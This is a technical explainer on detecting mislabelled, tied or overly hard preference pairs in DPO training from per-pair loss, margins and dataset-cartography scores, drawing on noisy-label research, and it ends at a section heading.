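# Training loss as a detector of mislabelled or overly hard preference pairs

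## Preference pairs, their training loss, and why a loss stays high

A preference pair is a prompt to a language model together with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Once a model can predict text and follow instructions, developers train it on thousands of these pairs so that it produces more of what people, or other models acting as judges, marked as better. Some of the labels are wrong, and others are right but depend on a difference between the responses that the model cannot yet learn from. Checking every pair by hand is expensive, but training already computes a loss for each pair, which is high when the model ranks the two responses against the label. Researchers have therefore tried to use this loss to find the bad pairs. They borrowed the idea from work on classification, where the small-loss criterion treats examples with low loss early in training as probably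 labelled correctly. However, a wrong label is only one of several causes of a high loss.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reprints some real preference pairs, including one whose prompt asks for spaces between the words of a run-together sentence about roof railings for cars. The chosen response is the sentence with its spaces restored. In the rejected response, the assistant giggles, bounces and explains what a roof railing is. Few people would dispute that label, and the pair is also easy for models. It had one of the three lowest losses in its dataset when Gao and colleagues scored it with versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had not been trained on it.

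### From a judgement to a loss

Preference training mostly rests on a model of comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model each response y has a hidden score r(y), its reward, and the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(y₁) / (exp r(y₁) + exp r(y₂)) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. (Rewards also depend on the prompt, which the formulas here leave out.) Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives the better response about 88%. So even with perfectly honest judges the model expects some labels to go against the better response: about 12 in 100 at a gap of 2.

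*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the older way of training on such data, which has two stages. Developers first build a reward model. They add a layer to the fine-tuned language model so that it outputs a single number, the reward, for each response, and they adjust the weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of σ(reward of the chosen response − reward of the rejected one). Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high rewards while staying close to the fine-tuned model.

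Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. Their derivation starts from the goal of the reinforcement-learning stage: the highest reward, less a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, which is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to response y. The language model that best meets the goal has a known form,

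π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is too expensive to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and Z drops out on subtracting one response's reward from the other's. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, what remains is the margin:

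m = β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))

The margin m is positive when training has raised the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, and negative when training has lowered it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the language model in training gives the labelled order a probability of σ(m). The loss for each pair is −log σ(m), and DPO minimises the average loss over the dataset.

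The choice of β matters when comparing losses or margins across papers. Rafailov and colleagues set it to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarisation, while Gao and colleagues use 0.01. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2 means that training has multiplied the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by e^20, whereas at β = 0.01 the factor is e^200. This difference doesn't affect the ranking of pairs by loss within one run, but a fixed cut-off taken from one paper has no clear meaning in another.

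### The pairs that pull hardest

The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), which makes the gradient of the per-pair loss

−β σ(−m) · (∇ log π(y⁺) − ∇ log π(y⁻))

A training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to σ(−m). This weight is the probability the model assigns to the rejected response being the preferred one.

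| Margin m | Per-pair loss −log σ(m) | Gradient weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

The pairs that most contradict the model influence its training most. A pair with a margin of −2 has more than seven times the weight of one with a margin of 2. The weight never exceeds 1, but the loss keeps rising by roughly one for each further unit of negative margin.

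Rafailov and colleagues present this weighting as a strength of DPO. They report that a naive version without it can make the language model degenerate, and their samples show summaries that end in one word repeated over and over. The weighting concentrates training on the pairs the model still gets wrong, which helps when the labels are correct. If a label is reversed, however, training pushes the model towards the worse response, and the push gets stronger the better the model has learned from the rest of the data.

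How far a pair moves the model also depends on the term in brackets, whose size varies from pair to pair. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the combined effect in a model of 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked how much of each batch's gradient energy, a measure of the size of the pairs' gradients, came from the top 30% of pairs. The energy was fairly evenly spread early in training, then became increasingly concentrated while accuracy on validation pairs stalled or fell. Liu and colleagues ran DPO for three epochs to bring the effect out, but ran their own method for only one. A concentrated gradient does not by itself show that the dominant pairs were mislabelled.

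### Why the loss is uninformative at the start

At the first step of a DPO run, the trained model is identical to the starting model. Both probability ratios in the margin therefore equal 1, their logarithms are zero, and m = 0 for every pair. Every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and a weight of 0.50, so neither value can distinguish a mislabelled pair from a correctly labelled one. This holds even if the starting model assigns the rejected response a million times the probability of the chosen one, because the margin measures only change since the start.

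The losses separate as training on other pairs changes how the model scores this one. This takes time. Liu and colleagues regard early margins as unstable, so their method acts on margins only after 30% of the training steps. Each update on a pair also lowers that pair's own loss, whether its label is right or wrong, so a low loss late in a long run may reflect only repeated exposure. Scoring the pair with a model that never trained on it avoids this problem.

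A reward model's losses may vary from pair to pair even before preference training begins. Its margin is the difference between two scores, with no starting model to subtract, and nothing forces those scores to be equal. This early variation comes from an output layer that has not been trained on any labels, so it is no better as evidence of mislabelling than DPO's uniform starting loss of 0.69.

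### Three causes of a persistently high loss

In a reversed pair, the worse response is labelled as chosen. For example, a dataset might have "Sydney" as the chosen answer to a question about the capital of Australia and "Canberra" as the rejected one, because an annotator misremembered or misclicked. As the model learns from the rest of the data to favour accurate answers, its margin on this pair falls below zero and the loss rises. The remedy is to swap the labels, or to delete the pair if nobody can check it.

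In a near-tie, by contrast, neither response is clearly better. For example, a user asks for a name for a grey kitten, the responses are "Ash" and "Smoky", and a panel of judges would split evenly between them. Choosing either one would not be a mistake, and the label offers no general lesson to learn. An ideal model would keep the margin near zero and the loss near 0.69 throughout training.

Real near-ties are common enough to matter. When Rafailov and colleagues asked volunteers to compare summaries from two well-performing models, they agreed with one another 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 87% when one summary came from a much weaker setting. If every comparison had the same odds and the judges decided independently, 65% agreement would correspond to a split of about 77 to 23. A model that had learned those odds perfectly would have a loss of 0.26 on a pair with the majority's label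 and 1.49 on a pair with the minority's. The second loss is high even though there was no clerical error and the model didn't fail. Swapping individual labels is a poor fix. It makes more sense to ask more judges and train towards the split they produce, or to let the data record a tie, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) aims to do.

The remaining cause is an overly hard pair, where the label is correct but the model cannot yet learn usefully from the difference. Suppose a pair contains two page-long proofs of the same theorem, and the rejected one divides in its ninth line by a quantity that might be zero. A mathematician would confirm the label. A small model may detect no difference, or may pick up an irrelevant one, such as the tidier layout of the flawed proof. In the second case, its margin drifts below zero, as it would for a reversed pair.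 Swapping the labels would train the model to prefer the flawed proof. Developers would do better to leave the pair out for this model, introduce it later in training, or save it for a larger model. Gao and colleagues argue that training on such pairs harms the model, and they report higher win rates after removing the pairs with the highest loss.

Any of these three causes could produce a loss of 0.9 (a margin of about −0.4), and they can occur together. One of the three highest-loss pairs that Gao and colleagues print has a multiple-choice question about World Cup tickets as its prompt. The rejected response is the single word "Yes". The chosen response talks enthusiastically about passports and football for a paragraph and never names an option. The label looks wrong, but the chosen response's chatty style is also very different from that of the chosen responses in the easy pairs, and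 either could keep the loss high.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different classification, dividing the quality of preference data into heterogeneity (annotators who want different things), distinguishability and noise. Noise covers reversed pairs. Heterogeneity is one source of near-ties, since a panel can split when its members have different values as well as when the responses are equally good. Overly hard pairs don't fit neatly into any of the three categories, because hardness depends on the model as much as on the data.

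One test for a reversed pair is whether swapping its labels would lower the loss. The loss after swapping is −log σ(−m), so the original loss minus the swapped loss is exactly −m. The test therefore flags every pair with a negative margin and adds no information beyond the margin itself. The CompassDPO method of Liu and colleagues uses this difference to choose a few strongly negative pairs in each batch, and for those it mixes in some of the swapped loss. It caps the influence of the remaining high-loss pairs without discarding them, on the grounds that many may be hard pairs that are still useful. This is sensible, but after the warm-up period the choice between the two treatments depends only on the margins in the batch, so a correct pair that the model gets badly wrong can still receive the treatment meant for a reversed one.

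Gao and colleagues swapped the labels of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss in Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a dataset of preference pairs. The swap did not remove the drop in performance that these pairs had caused, and Gao and colleagues conclude that wrong labels were not its main cause. The result rules out nearly all of these pairs being reversed. It is weaker evidence against a substantial minority being reversed, because if fewer than half of the swapped labels had been wrong, the swap would have introduced more errors than it corrected.

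### Datasets and benchmarks

Studies of this question use the same few datasets. UltraFeedback-binarized is a widely used alignment dataset with known labelling errors. Argilla-dpo-mix-7k is much smaller and has a reputation for quality. TL;DR consists of Reddit posts with human preferences between summaries of them.

Researchers mostly use other models to judge the trained models. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a model's responses to 805 test prompts beat GPT-4-Turbo's. It reports both a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard reports a win rate against an earlier GPT-4, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 or GPT-4-Turbo grades responses from 1 to 10. Gao and colleagues list results in which ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback-binarized raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's length-controlled win rate on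 AlpacaEval 2 from 8.4% to 15.1%, and its GPT-4 grade on MT-Bench from 6.3 to 7.3.

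## From classification to preference pairs: scores computed from training runs

Researchers first used training loss to find wrong labels in the data for classifiers, networks that sort pictures or sentences into a fixed set of classes. A large network can fit even random labels, so a low loss at the end of training is not evidence that a label is right. The order in which the network fits its examples is more informative.

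### Clean patterns before wrong labels

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, studied this order on two small image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes). They replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, and then fell. The networks had learned general patterns from the correctly labelled images before they memorised the random labels.

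The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains this through gradients. Correctly labelled pictures of the same class push the network's weights in similar directions, so their effects add up. Wrong labels push in conflicting directions and largely cancel out early in training. This is the basis of the small-loss criterion, which *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls a cornerstone of methods for learning with noisy labels.

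Another experiment by Arpit and colleagues points to a weakness in the rule. They trained a network for one epoch (one pass through the data) from each of 100 random starting points, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When they replaced the images with random noise, all the examples were about equally hard. So a network reliably gets some examples in ordinary data wrong early in training, even when nobody has tampered with the labels, and a high early loss picks out these examples as well as the mislabelled ones.

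*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) turned the small-loss criterion into a training method. It trains two networks together from different random starting points. In each batch, each network selects the examples on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. If a single network chose its own training data, its mistakes would compound, because training on a mislabelled example lowers the loss on that example and makes the network more likely to select it again. Two networks should make different mistakes, so each should filter out some of the other's.

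The share of each batch that the networks keep in epoch T is

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1)

where τ is the noise rate, the share of labels that are wrong. The networks keep nearly everything at first, and after ten epochs they drop a share equal to the noise rate. On CIFAR-10, with 45% of the labels in each class changed to one particular other class, Co-teaching reached a test accuracy of 72.62%, against 49.50% for ordinary training. With only 20% of labels changed, at random, the gain was smaller (82.32% against 76.25%), and a method that estimates how often each class gets mistaken for each other class did better, at 84.55%.

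In these experiments, Han and colleagues knew the noise rate because they had added the noise themselves. They also tested values of τ that differed from the noise rate, using MNIST with 45% wrong labels. Accuracy was 66.74% with τ at half the noise rate, 87.63% at the noise rate, 97.89% at 1.25 times the noise rate, and 69.47% at 1.5 times. Someone with a dataset of unknown quality would have little chance of finding the best setting without a trusted set of labels to tune on.

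### A cut-off from a class that does not exist

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, found a way to set the cut-off without knowing the noise rate. A classifier gives each example x a raw score zᵢ for every class i. At each epoch t they take the gap between the score of the labelled class y and the highest score among the other classes, and they average this gap over all T epochs:

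Mₜ = z_y − max zᵢ over i ≠ y

AUM = (1/T) · (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_T)

Pleiss and colleagues call the gap a margin and the average the area under the margin. Suppose a picture of a bird has the label "dog". Training on that picture raises its "dog" score, while training on other pictures of birds raises its "bird" score. The "bird" score is higher for most of the run, so the average is strongly negative. Averaging is necessary because the margin is noisy from epoch to epoch. When they plotted the margin for one correctly labelled and one mislabelled image, the two curves crossed several times, but the running averages separated after the first few epochs and stayed apart.

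Zero would be a poor cut-off for this average. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative average when 40% of all labels were wrong. So Pleiss and colleagues deliberately mislabel some examples. They pick N/(c + 1) of the N training examples at random, where c is the number of classes, and assign them to an extra, fake class. The network can fit these labels only by memorising them, so their averages show what a mislabelled example looks like on this dataset. The method flags any remaining example whose average is no higher than the 99th percentile of the fake class. A second run with a different fake class covers the examples that were in the first run's fake class. Both runs stop about halfway through a normal training schedule, before the network has memorised much, so together they take about as much compute as one ordinary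 run.

On CIFAR-100 with no added noise, the method flagged 13% of the images, and removing them cut the test error from 33.0% to 31.8%. On ImageNet, whose labels were checked more carefully, it flagged under 3%, and removing them barely changed the test error (24.2% before, 24.4% after).

The method fails when the errors are systematic. Pleiss and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-10 class to the next class. Removing the flagged images left a test error of 41.3%, compared with 43.7% for ordinary training and 16.0% for the best competing method. If 40% of bird pictures have the label "dog", the network learns to give "dog" a probability of about 40% for any bird. The mislabelled birds then fit a pattern the network has learned, and their averages rise above those of the fake class. Pleiss and colleagues consider such extreme noise uncommon in practice.

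But human errors tend to have a pattern. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared people's wrong labels for CIFAR images with artificial errors at the same rate, and found that networks memorised the human errors more easily. The paper attributes this to people making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous pictures, whereas artificial errors can affect any picture. Tests with random label changes therefore overstate how well the small-loss criterion will work on real annotations.

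### Confidence and variability

Later in 2020 Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Dataset Cartography*, applied a similar idea to language tasks. They trained a language model called RoBERTa-large for E epochs and recorded the probability pₑ that it gave to each example's label at the end of each epoch. From these probabilities they computed two numbers per example:

confidence μ = (1/E) · (p₁ + … + p_E)

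variability s = √[ ((p₁ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²) / E ]

Confidence is the mean probability the model assigns to the label across epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. Correctness is the share of epochs in which the model's prediction matches the label. Plotting confidence against variability gives a map with three regions. Easy-to-learn examples, usually the large majority, have high confidence and low variability. Hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability, because the model's predictions disagree with the label throughout training. Ambiguous examples have high variability, because the model's predictions keep changing.

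One of their datasets, WinoGrande, resembles preference data in form. Each item is a sentence with a gap, and the model has to pick which of two words fills it. For example, it might have to decide whether a man bought roses instead of carnations because the roses or the carnations were more beautiful. To test whether the map could reveal wrong labels, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of WinoGrande's labels, retrained the model, and fitted a linear classifier to tell flipped from unflipped items. Using confidence alone, the classifier achieved an F1 score of 100%, meaning it found every flipped label and flagged no unflipped ones. Using variability alone, it achieved 70%.

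The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the flipped labels came from the easy-to-learn region, where the model's predictions were confident and almost certainly right, and the evaluation used equal numbers of flipped and unflipped items. Flipped labels on hard items would have stood out much less.

In a more realistic check on natural errors, they ran the same classifier on the original datasets. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 items in WinoGrande and some 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the researchers then relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. They judged 67% of the flagged WinoGrande items to be mislabelled or ambiguous, against 13% of the unflagged ones. For SNLI the figures were 76% and 4%. Items with low confidence were clearly more likely to have problems, but "mislabelled or ambiguous"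 combines errors with items that have no single right answer. Confidence also tracked human agreement on a part of SNLI with several annotations per item. People often disagreed on items where confidence was low, and variability added little information about agreement once confidence was known.

Low confidence didn't mean that an item was bad for training, either. A model trained only on the hardest third of WinoGrande reached 77.9% accuracy on validation items, against 73.3% for a random third and 79.7% for the whole dataset. Training on the most variable third gave slightly better accuracy than the hardest third, at 78.7%. A model trained only on the most variable 17% never rose above chance, but training succeeded when Swayamdipta and colleagues replaced a tenth of those items with easy ones.

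### What changes with preference pairs

A preference pair can be treated as an example with two classes, the labelled order of the responses and the reverse order. The gap between the two class scores then corresponds to the DPO margin m, and the probability of the label is σ(m). Confidence, variability and the area under the margin apply directly to preference pairs, with the area under the margin being the average of m over epochs.

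The fake class has no counterpart for preference pairs, because two responses can come in only two orders and the DPO loss has no list of classes to extend. The nearest substitute would be to reverse a random sample of pairs and use their margins as the cut-off. Pleiss and colleagues preferred a fake class partly because assigning random existing labels can accidentally correct examples that were already wrong. With ten classes, a random label corrects a mislabelled example one time in ten, but reversing a mislabelled pair always corrects it. The reversed pairs would also teach the model wrong preferences, which a fake class avoids.

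Having only two possible orders also affects the noise. Random errors among ten classes spread over nine wrong answers, so no wrong answer gets many of them, whereas every error in preference data supports the one alternative. If hurried annotators tend to choose the longer of two answers even when it is worse, their errors share a pattern that the model can learn as early as it learns anything else, and those mislabelled pairs will then have a low loss.

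Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. Most methods from classification assume that the error rate is uniform within a class, but in preference data it varies by item, and complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. They estimated noise rates for five datasets using Cleanlab, software that flags labels at odds with a model's predictions. The estimates ranged from 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF to 47.77% for SHP, with UltraFeedback at 6.09% and HH-RLHF at 38.97%. Methods such as Co-teaching require the noise rate as an input, and no single default would be sensible across that range.

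The highest of these estimates should not be read as rates of clerical error, because a dataset of two-way comparisons with nearly half its labels reversed would contain almost no information about preferences. Cleanlab presumably also flags near-ties and cases that the underlying model found hard. Pan and colleagues work with ratings of single responses, so their figures don't translate directly into shares of reversed pairs.

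Another problem is that preference labels are partly random. Honest judges often disagree about which of two responses is better, whereas they would agree that a photograph shows a bird. If judges split 77 to 23, even a perfect model has a high loss on the pairs with the minority's label, so the small-loss criterion would discard them. The remaining labels would look unanimous, and a model trained on them would become more certain than people are.

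Preference training is also short. Gao and colleagues, for example, ran DPO for one epoch, so the training log would contain only one loss per pair, with no trajectory to average. If the software records that loss before updating on the pair, memorisation of the pair does not affect it, but it depends heavily on when the pair appeared in the run. A pair in the first batch has a loss of 0.69 whatever its label, while a pair in the last batch is scored by a nearly finished model. Running more epochs would give a trajectory but would require more computation and increase memorisation.

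Finally, response length affects the margin. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the words or pieces of words from which a language model builds text:

log π(y) = log π(first token) + log π(second token | first) + …

Suppose β = 0.01, and training raises the log-probability of each chosen token by 0.05 on average and lowers that of each rejected token by 0.05. If both responses have 400 tokens, the margin is 0.01 × (20 + 20) = 0.4. If both have 20 tokens, it is 0.02, and the loss barely moves from 0.69. Long pairs can therefore reach either end of a loss ranking more easily than short ones. A reversed pair with one-word answers, such as "Sydney" and "Canberra", may stay in the middle unless training changes the probabilities of those words a lot.

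### Scores for a preference pair

The simplest score is the per-pair loss −log σ(m) at each epoch, which researchers can use on its own or average over the run. Cartography's two measures become the mean and standard deviation of σ(m) over epochs. Both approaches require several epochs, and both are affected by training on the pair itself.

Gao and colleagues avoid that effect by scoring only pairs outside the training set. One of their scores is the learned step, the training step after which the margin stays above a fixed threshold:

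learned step = the smallest t such that m at every later step exceeds 0.4

A higher learned step means a harder pair. A margin of 0.4 gives the labelled order a probability of only about 60%, but at the paper's β of 0.01 it means the ratio of the two responses' probabilities has changed by a factor of e^40. The margin must also stay above 0.4, so if it crosses early and later dips below, only the final crossing counts.

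Computing the learned step requires scoring every pair after every model update. Gao and colleagues did this for 300 test pairs, whose learned steps ranged from 1 to 948, but doing it for a whole dataset would take far too much computation. For whole datasets, they use the held-out loss, which is the ordinary DPO loss on a pair, computed with a scoring model that was not trained on that pair.

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
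2. Train one scoring model with DPO on each half, starting from the same fine-tuned model.
3. Use each scoring model to compute the loss on every pair in the half that it has not seen.
4. Repeat the first three steps with two new random splits, so that every pair has three losses.
5. Average the three losses for each pair and rank the pairs from lowest to highest.

This requires six extra training runs before the main one. Each uses half the data, so at one epoch each they process as many pairs as three full runs, and scoring the pairs takes additional compute. But finished models score each pair without having trained on it, so the score does not depend on the pair's position in a training order. Gao and colleagues report that the averaged held-out loss ranks pairs much as the averaged learned step does, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 for the four models they tested.

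Holding pairs out prevents the scoring model from memorising their labels, but it doesn't help detect errors that both halves share. If annotators favoured long answers throughout the dataset, both scoring models will learn this bias, and a pair mislabelled because of it will have a low held-out loss.

The procedure also only ranks pairs, with no equivalent of the fake class to show where the mislabelled ones might begin. Gao and colleagues call a pair difficult when its held-out loss is in the top part of the distribution, and they suggest tuning how much data to keep against a benchmark such as AlpacaEval 2. A cut-off chosen this way reflects what improved the trained model, which may have little to do with whether the pairs above it are mislabelled.

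### Three pairs over four epochs

These scores can disagree. Suppose, for example, that a DPO run lasts four epochs and three pairs have the following margins at the end of each epoch.

| Pair | Margins m | Probabilities σ(m) | Mean of σ(m) | Spread of σ(m) | Mean loss | Last loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.0 | 0.62, 0.82, 0.92, 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| B | −0.8, −1.0, −0.2, 1.2 | 0.31, 0.27, 0.45, 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.26 |
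| C | 0.3, −0.3, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.57, 0.43, 0.60, 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For pair B, the mean is (0.31 + 0.27 + 0.45 + 0.77)/4 = 0.45. The four probabilities differ from it by −0.14, −0.18, 0.00 and 0.32. The mean of the squared differences is about 0.039, and the spread is its square root, 0.20.

Pair A belongs in the easy-to-learn region because its confidence is high and its variability is modest, with most of that variability coming from the first epoch. Pair B has the lowest confidence and the highest variability of the three, which places it between the hard-to-learn and ambiguous regions. The model's ranking of pair B was opposite to the label for three epochs and then matched it. Either eventually memorising a reversed label or slowly learning a difficult but correct one would produce this trajectory.

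Pair C has a mean close to 0.5 and varies little during training, as one would expect of a near-tie. None of the three regions of Swayamdipta and colleagues fits it well. Their ambiguous examples are those whose predictions vary a lot during training, whereas a model that has correctly learned that people are evenly split should settle near 0.5. Near-ties therefore belong at the left edge of the map, halfway up.

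A filter that used only the last epoch's loss would remove pair C first and miss pair B, whose final loss of 0.26 suggests that the model has learned it fairly well. But B has the highest mean loss, and it also had the highest loss in each of the first two epochs, at 1.17 and 1.31. The average margin ranks the pairs in the same order as the mean loss, with 1.88 for A, 0.13 for C and −0.20 for B.

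The learned step gives a different result again, at least if we apply its threshold to epochs instead of steps. Pair A is above 0.4 from the first epoch, B reaches 0.4 only in the fourth, and C never does. By this measure C is the hardest pair, although its label may be reasonable. The learned step does not distinguish a pair where the model keeps favouring the rejected response from one where it has no strong preference, because both stay below the threshold.

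### Response quality in place of training epochs

In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) adapted the cartography map so that it needs no training run. They score the quality of every response to a prompt and plot the mean of the scores against their variance. The scores can come from a language model acting as judge, a reward model, or each response's similarity to a reference answer written by GPT-4o. Low variability on this map means that the responses to a prompt are about equally good, whereas in cartography it means that a model's prediction for one example stayed about the same during training. When a prompt has only two responses, ranking by variance is the same as ranking by the difference between their scores, so near-ties rank lowest.

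UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt. They put the third of its prompts with the highest variance in one part and split the rest into a high-quality and a low-quality half. They then trained models on each part with DPO and with SimPO, a variant of DPO whose loss leaves out the comparison with the starting model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval for LLaMA-3-8B, which scored 3.95% before preference training.

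| Training data | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 18.19% | 17.54% |
| High quality, low variance | 17.73% | 25.24% |
| Low quality, low variance | 11.55% | 5.17% |
| High variance | 8.59% | 4.23% |
| Random third | 13.47% | 4.90% |

With SimPO, training on the high-quality, low-variance third beat training on the full dataset by almost eight points. With DPO, it came close to the full dataset but did not exceed it. Lee and colleagues argue that the model learns more from close comparisons between good responses than from large differences in quality, which are too obvious to teach it much. If so, developers should be wary of discarding all near-ties.

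The SimPO results call for some caution. Training on a random third of the data barely improved the model. The third with the highest quality, regardless of variance, reached only 4.82%, and the third with the lowest variance, regardless of quality, reached 6.30%, yet combining the two criteria gave 25.24%. Differences this large suggest that the model improved substantially in some runs and hardly trained at all in others, in which case the training settings may account for part of the gap.

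Lee and colleagues also use the quality scores to check labels. For each prompt, they compute the cosine similarity between the annotators' ratings and their own scores, and flag the prompt if the similarity is low. One flagged prompt asks who sings "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the film *Overboard*, and requests a short answer. The reference answer is LaVern Baker. A response that gave only that name was rated 2.75 in UltraFeedback, while one that answered "Cher" and went on to another question was rated 3.25. A preference pair built from these ratings would be reversed, and the comparison with a reference answer revealed this without any training.

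Cosine similarity is a crude measure for this purpose, however, because it does not test whether the two sets of numbers rank the responses in the same order. Suppose annotators rate two responses 3 and 4. Quality scores of 0.9 and 0.8 reverse that order but have a similarity of 0.98 to the ratings, while scores of 0.2 and 0.9 preserve the order but have a similarity of only 0.91. The measure penalises large differences between scores more than a wrong order, which may be one reason Lee and colleagues found many of the low values in the high-variance region.

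They tested the label check by training LLaMA-3-8B on the 1% of the data with the lowest similarity, once with the original labels and once with labels derived from their scores. Compared with the original labels, the new ones raised the MT-Bench win rate from 25.6% to 28.8% under DPO but lowered it from 30.9% to 28.1% under SimPO. All four results were within 3.1 percentage points of the model's 27.8% win rate before any preference training.

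## Theory: when a reversed pair has a higher loss than a correct one

The work on classifiers gives some reason to expect high losses on wrong labels, but it doesn't show how much higher the loss should be for reversed preference pairs than for correct ones, or when the difference should disappear. Liang, Chen and colleagues worked this out for DPO under a simple model of labelling errors in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs* (2024), and used the result to design a training method called ROPO. A later version, *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reports tests under four practical kinds of error as well as random reversals.

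In this model, labelling has two steps. A judge compares responses y₁ and y₂ and prefers y₁ with probability P, given by the Bradley-Terry model. A random error then reverses the judge's choice with probability η, which is below one half and the same for every pair. A pair is reversed if this error occurred and correct if the label matches the judge's choice.

### The best fit to partly reversed labels

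The recorded label can favour y₁ in two ways. Either the judge preferred y₁ and the label survived, or the judge preferred y₂ and the error reversed it. The total probability is

Q = P(1 − η) + (1 − P)η = P + (1 − 2P)η

Suppose the model in training gives a probability of p to y₁ being preferred. Its average DPO loss over many labels of this comparison is

−Q log p − (1 − Q) log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives Q/p = (1 − Q)/(1 − p), which holds only at p = Q. The best-fitting DPO model therefore reproduces the frequencies of the recorded labels, including the errors. Its prediction differs from the true preference probability by 2η|P − ½|, always toward 50%. With 30% of labels reversed, a true preference of 90% becomes 66%, and one of 60% becomes 54%. A true preference of 50% doesn't change, because reversals in the two directions cancel.

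### How close to the best fit a model must be

Now take two different pairs. Pair 1 is correct, and its judge made a choice that had probability P₁. Pair 2 is reversed, and its judge's original choice had probability P₂. The best-fitting model gives these probabilities to the recorded labels:

pair 1: P₁ + (1 − 2P₁)η

pair 2: 1 − P₂ − (1 − 2P₂)η

The difference between them simplifies to (1 − 2η)(P₁ + P₂ − 1). When it is positive, the correct pair has the lower loss.

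A real model will miss the best fit by some amount, say up to ε on each pair. In the worst case it underrates the label of pair 1 by ε and overrates that of pair 2 by ε, which uses up 2ε of the difference. The correct pair is therefore guaranteed the lower loss only if

ε < (1 − 2η)/2 × (P₁ + P₂ − 1)

Two cases show how much the condition varies.

| | η = 30%, P₁ = P₂ = 60% | η = 10%, P₁ = P₂ = 90% |
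|---|---|---|
| Best-fit probability of the correct pair's label | 54% | 82% |
| Best-fit probability of the reversed pair's label | 46% | 18% |
| Loss on the correct pair | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Loss on the reversed pair | 0.78 | 1.71 |
| Largest safe error ε | 4 points | 32 points |

In the left-hand case, a model whose probabilities differ from human preference probabilities by 5 percentage points may rank the two pairs in the wrong order. Few people would expect a language model to be more accurate than that.

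Part of the difficulty comes from disagreement between judges, which an earlier result for classifiers leaves out. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021) assumes that each example has one true class. With two classes and random label changes at rate η, its condition becomes ε < (1 − 2η)/2, which allows an error of 20 points at η = 30% and 40 points at η = 10%. The condition for preference pairs has the extra factor P₁ + P₂ − 1 to account for disagreement. If judges pick the better response 60% of the time, that factor is 0.2 and the allowed error falls to a fifth.

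### A worst case, and an average one

The condition is a worst-case guarantee and doesn't predict how many reversed pairs a loss ranking will find. A model that is 10 points off in the left-hand case might give the two labels 44% and 56%, which reverses their order, or 64% and 36%, which separates them better than the best fit does. A model could therefore fail the condition on many pairs and still be a useful detector on average.

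Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a good detector either. If 90% of judges would choose the better response in every comparison, and errors then reverse 10% of the labels, a perfectly fitted model has a higher loss on the labels that favour the worse response. These make up 18% of the data. Half of them are reversed majority judgements (90% × 10% = 9%), and the other half are correctly recorded minority judgements (10% × 90% = 9%). With 60% agreement and 30% reversals, 46% of pairs have the higher loss, and only 39% of those are reversed, compared with 30% of pairs picked at random.

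The separation condition allows for these minority judgements, because P₁ is the probability of the choice the judge of pair 1 made. If that judge was in a minority of 10% and P₂ is 90%, then P₁ + P₂ − 1 is zero and the two pairs have the same loss. If P₂ is 60% instead, P₁ + P₂ − 1 is negative, and the reversed pair has the lower loss even under the best-fitting model.

### From fitting to memorising

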